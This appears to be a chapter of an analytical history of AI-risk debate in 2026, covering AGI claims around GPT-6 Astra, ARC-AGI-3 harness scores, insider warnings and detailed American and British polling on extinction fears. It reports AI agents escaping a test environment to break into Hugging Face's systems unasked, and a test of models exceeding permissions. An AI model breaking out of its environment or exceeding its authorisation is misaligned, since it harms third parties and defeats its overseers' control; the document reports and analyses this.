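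Tina Law fears that lobbyists are telling policymakers how AI will one day kill everyone, when policymakers should be dealing with its effects on people's lives now. Bareis and colleagues point to a Californian bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and the governor rejected in 2024. It was presented as a defence against catastrophes from models that did not yet exist, but it would also have required companies to test their models and made them legally liable. Many people worried about present harms want these measures too. Von der Leyen quoted the sentence on extinction while urging the European Parliament to pass the AI Act, much of which deals with present uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants.

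## Claims that AGI has arrived, and a worried majority, 2026

For most of this history, machines disobeyed people only in stories or staged tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had asked them to, and according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew about it at first. The break-in was far from machine dominance, but it supports Wiener's point that an off switch only helps people who know when to use it.

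The same month, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools that could slow automated AI development.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said that if people ask in a couple of years when AGI was created, the answer "might be about this model". A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

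Brockman's version is hard to refute because it is partly a forecast of what people will say later. That forecast may well be right, especially if later models are clearly general and people want a date for the beginning, but people who agree on the date could still disagree about what began.

The AGI Society compared both claims with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Neither man had named a test, and the society notes that none is generally accepted. One test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and another requires it to do the jobs people do. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI companies, and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. For Turing's own test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT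 models. Nobody had yet tried Astra on some of the other abilities the tests cover.

The society also warns against crediting one system with what another has done. A company with one system that excels at mathematics and another that can fill in spreadsheets doesn't necessarily have a system that can do both. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check.

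Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason seems to support only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show whether Astra has achieved it.

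### Two scores for one model

Brockman drew attention to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small, unfamiliar game worlds. When ARC Prize launched it in March, people solved all 135 games without instructions, while every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Six months later, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how ARC Prize connected it to the games.

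The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, it gets

(human moves ÷ machine moves)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. A model that needs twice as many moves as that person scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Astra's 62.7% therefore need not mean that it failed to finish more than a third of the games.

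A model needs a harness to play, the software that shows it the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI explained the drawback in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. The effect was rather like a chess game in which a new player takes over after each move, with part of the score sheet and a few notes from the last player.

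The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarises older material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

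Which score is fairer depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under the standard conditions, where it must decide for itself what is worth remembering. OpenAI replies that its customers use models with the memory settings on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use and ruled out only harnesses built for the benchmark. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer, since the human players did not forget their plans after every move.

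The most widely shared figures, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had published the same misleading comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase for models released in the same year.

Astra did not improve as much on every test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on a broad index of abilities, the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra did cross a threshold between narrow and general intelligence, the index did not show it.

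After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built a new test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. OpenAI reported that, without the public version's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. This is an improvement on the fault that had just caused trouble, but it is less reassuring about faults that have not caused trouble yet, because nobody has had a reason to test for them.

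### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic within a week of Astra's launch. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because they expected no rival to be as careful.

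Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, this resignation was different because senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

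Nolan observes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that AI researchers gave when AI Impacts asked them about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's claim is stronger, however. He was talking about everyone dying within ten years, while the survey question set no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Someone who thought the survey's 10% was about right, but spread it over a century or more, would find Hubinger's estimate far too high.

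It is also one person's estimate, and there is no record of past extinctions to check it against. Hubinger knows far more than most people about how well alignment methods work, but his estimate also depends on how governments would respond to a dangerous machine, and he has no such advantage in predicting that.

Some people, including the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, suspected that the warnings were publicity. Coxon had anticipated the charge. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a thread quoted in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), adding that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. The timing was awkward because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's valuation might approach $2 trillion. Warning that a machine could kill everyone also makes it sound impressive. But an investor who believed Hubinger would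 have to expect governments to restrict the company severely, so the warning would be a strange way to sell shares.

### Calls to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded that month with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman and Elon Musk also said it was time to slow down, as The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but Amodei and Altman had not.

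Their change of position weakens the complaint that company heads endorse only warnings that require nothing of them, but doesn't fully answer it, because calling for a slowdown requires little of them until one happens. OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their agents' unauthorised actions. Yet OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

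Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, headlined a meeting in Washington called the "Pro-Human Assembly", though they agree on very little else. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes the meeting.

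On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He planned to pursue such an agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham was serious, though he was asking for much less than Butler's "war to the death" against every machine.

Musk had declared the singularity in November, which drew a retort from Yann LeCun. That claim is even harder to check than a claim about AGI, because there is no benchmark to cite. In Vinge's sense, a singularity would mean that existing models of the world had stopped working, but pollsters could still predict fairly well what Americans would say about AI.

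### What Americans told pollsters that autumn

The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune reported the results in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity was "almost certain" to 17% of respondents, "significant" to 20% and "moderate" to 26%. The 63% in the headlines combines all three groups, and without the "moderate" group the figure is 37%. The poll attached no number to "moderate", so a person might choose it for a risk of 2% or of 40%.

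A CBS News poll published on 18 September 2026, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow the technology down but not stop it.

A four-day Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 39% called AI's present effect on society negative and 11% called it positive, while the other half were unsure or gave no answer. Many people seem to worry about AI's future effects without having a settled view of its present ones.

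Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so by themselves.

A majority feared for human survival, but only a third worried more about the machines than about their users. This is the distinction in step 5 of the argument, between machines with the wrong aims and owners with the wrong incentives. Other answers suggest that much of the suspicion falls on the owners. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In May, CBS News (2026) had found that 78% thought the companies were trying to use AI to gain more power, and the same share thought they wanted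 to replace human workers. Yet in Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

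### How the question changes the answer

The share of Americans who report fearing extinction by AI varies widely depending on how pollsters ask. In the table, the Quinnipiac and Politico figures are from September 2026. The others come from two YouGov surveys (2025) and a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| What the pollster asked | When | Result |
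|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% at least moderate |
| Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | June 2025 | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
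| The likeliest causes of extinction, choosing up to three | August 2025 | 16% chose AI |

Some of the differences could reflect the passage of time, but the same firm obtained the 43% and the 16% in the same country two months apart. In the August survey, YouGov gave its 1,128 respondents a list on which AI competed with nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). When asked about AI alone, people can express concern without considering it a leading danger.

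"Concerned" is also ambiguous, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*. Two people may both answer that they are very concerned, one because she thinks extinction is likely and the other because she thinks it very unlikely but so terrible that even a small chance worries her.

Asking for a probability avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how the answers are summarized. When Rethink Priorities (2024) reviewed its earlier American survey on extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, while the median was around 15%. A newspaper could truthfully report that the typical American thinks the risk is tiny, or that half of Americans put it at 15% or more.

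A condition in a survey question can also affect the answers. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Even an optimist could agree with that, since safeguards that allowed such harm would not normally be considered proper.

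Answers on policy also vary with the choices offered. Politico's poll offered two, and 48% preferred to pause development, on the grounds that AI was already "good enough", while 31% preferred to continue. Quinnipiac offered four. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if offered one.

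### Whether people are more worried than they were

The September figures about human survival cannot show that fear has grown unless someone asked the same question before. The best American series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked since 2021 how people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", though it worded the 2021 question slightly differently.

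| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came in less than eight months. The December 2022 survey took place two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many people had not yet tried it. By August 2023, Americans had seen GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction. The figure then stayed within two points for three years, although the models of 2026 could do far more than those of 2023. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, ended on 28 June 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in.

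Pew's question covers every worry about AI, from cheating at school to human extinction. YouGov (2023) asked Americans specifically about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. In YouGov's November survey, the share was 43%. It had fallen to 36% at the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reports, and was 37% in March 2025 before returning to 43% in June.

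This fear fell by ten points between 2023 and 2024, when it should have risen if it simply followed what machines can do. Publicity explains the fall better, because the open letters were no longer news by then. The recovery in 2025 has no such obvious cause. Over the same months, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47%, so growing pessimism about AI in general may have affected their answers about extinction. The later samples were also much smaller, and a six-point rise between two polls of about a thousand people is only just large enough to take seriously.

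YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports the longest series of polls, in which the firm asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing "Robots/artificial intelligence" rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in early 2022 and 17% in June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on AI risk. No other cause had gained in the preceding fifteen months. The share who wanted the government to have contingency plans for such threats rose from 27% in 2016 to 64%.

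Answers to the British question clearly change with the news. YouGov found that the share naming nuclear war rose from 43% to 61% within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But the share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten in 2023. The headlines seem to have changed what people thought would cause extinction more than whether they expected it in their lifetime.

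Polls showed little change in public worry about AI in the autumn of 2026. Unlike in the spring of 2023, there had been a real break-in, and company employees were talking about extinction within a decade. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be chance given the three-point margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

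People may have made up their minds in 2023, so that each new warning reaches an audience that has already decided whether to agree. Fear of extinction may also have jumped in September while general opinion stayed the same. These polls could have missed that change because none of them repeated an earlier question about human survival. A separate 2026 YouGov survey came closest, but it asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, so its 41% figure could include people thinking of nuclear weapons.

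### Use, politics and jobs

More Americans are using AI, but many of those who use it still worry about it. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who said they had never used an AI tool fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, while the share using AI to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. Their trust in what AI tells them did not rise with their use of it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users are worried about AI. In the YouGov survey at the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents.

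These figures compare different people, so they can't show how using AI affects anyone's level of worry. Worried people may read more about AI, and some daily users may use it only because their employer requires it. Still, the figures give little sign that familiarity is making the public much calmer.

Politics has had a more visible effect. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. In the Rutgers survey of August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, though the overall share was still 46%. In between, a Republican president who strongly favours AI had taken office, and many people probably judge a technology partly by who is promoting it. In Politico's poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but the share who thought it almost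 certain was 17% in both groups.

The fear that has grown most steadily since 2023 is about jobs. Pew found that 71% of Americans in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. A yearly poll by Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and Semafor reports that the figure was close to half among those under 30. Attitudes in the same poll had improved for two years before cooling in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

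People are more likely to expect AI to harm society than to harm them personally. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens between 31 March and 2 April, and found that 46% expected AI to be bad for society but only 28% expected it to be bad for their own lives. While 64% thought it would reduce the number of jobs in the country, only 36% of workers were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. King's College London found the same pattern in Britain, where people widely feared for jobs in general but worried somewhat less about their own.

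Britons are divided on AI rather than hostile to it. In June 2026 the ONS (2026), Britain's statistics office, found that 38% of adults thought AI brought more risks than benefits and 13% the reverse, while 43% thought the two were about equal. A 2025 survey that used Pew's question in 25 countries found a median of 34% more concerned than excited about AI. The share was 50% in the United States but only 16% in South Korea, whose own Go champion had publicly lost to AlphaGo, so news that machines are getting better can't be the only thing worrying Americans.

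### Fear without urgency

Few people rank AI among their top political concerns. In Jain's poll of registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

This apparent absurdity has several possible explanations. The question set no date, and someone who expects extinction in five hundred years can reasonably care more about the price of food. Others may think that no politician could prevent it. Some probably did not believe extinction was likely before the pollster called, and it is easy to agree that it is when the answer has no consequences.

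The YouGov survey of spring 2026 gives another reason to doubt that most worried people have the classic argument in mind. It asked how AI compared with professionals at various kinds of work, and how it would compare in ten years. AI was already better at translation according to 47% of respondents, and at creating software according to 34%. But only 12% thought it was better at running a business, and only 14% expected it to be better at this in ten years. For judging court cases, 13% expected AI to be better in ten years.

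This was before Astra, and opinions may have changed since. Still, the result is striking when compared with the polls on human survival. Good and Bostrom feared machines that would surpass people at everything, including planning and government. Many Americans seem to fear that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to become a better manager than their current one. They may be thinking of dangers that don't require superintelligence, such as an AI that helps someone build a weapon or one that people put in charge too soon.
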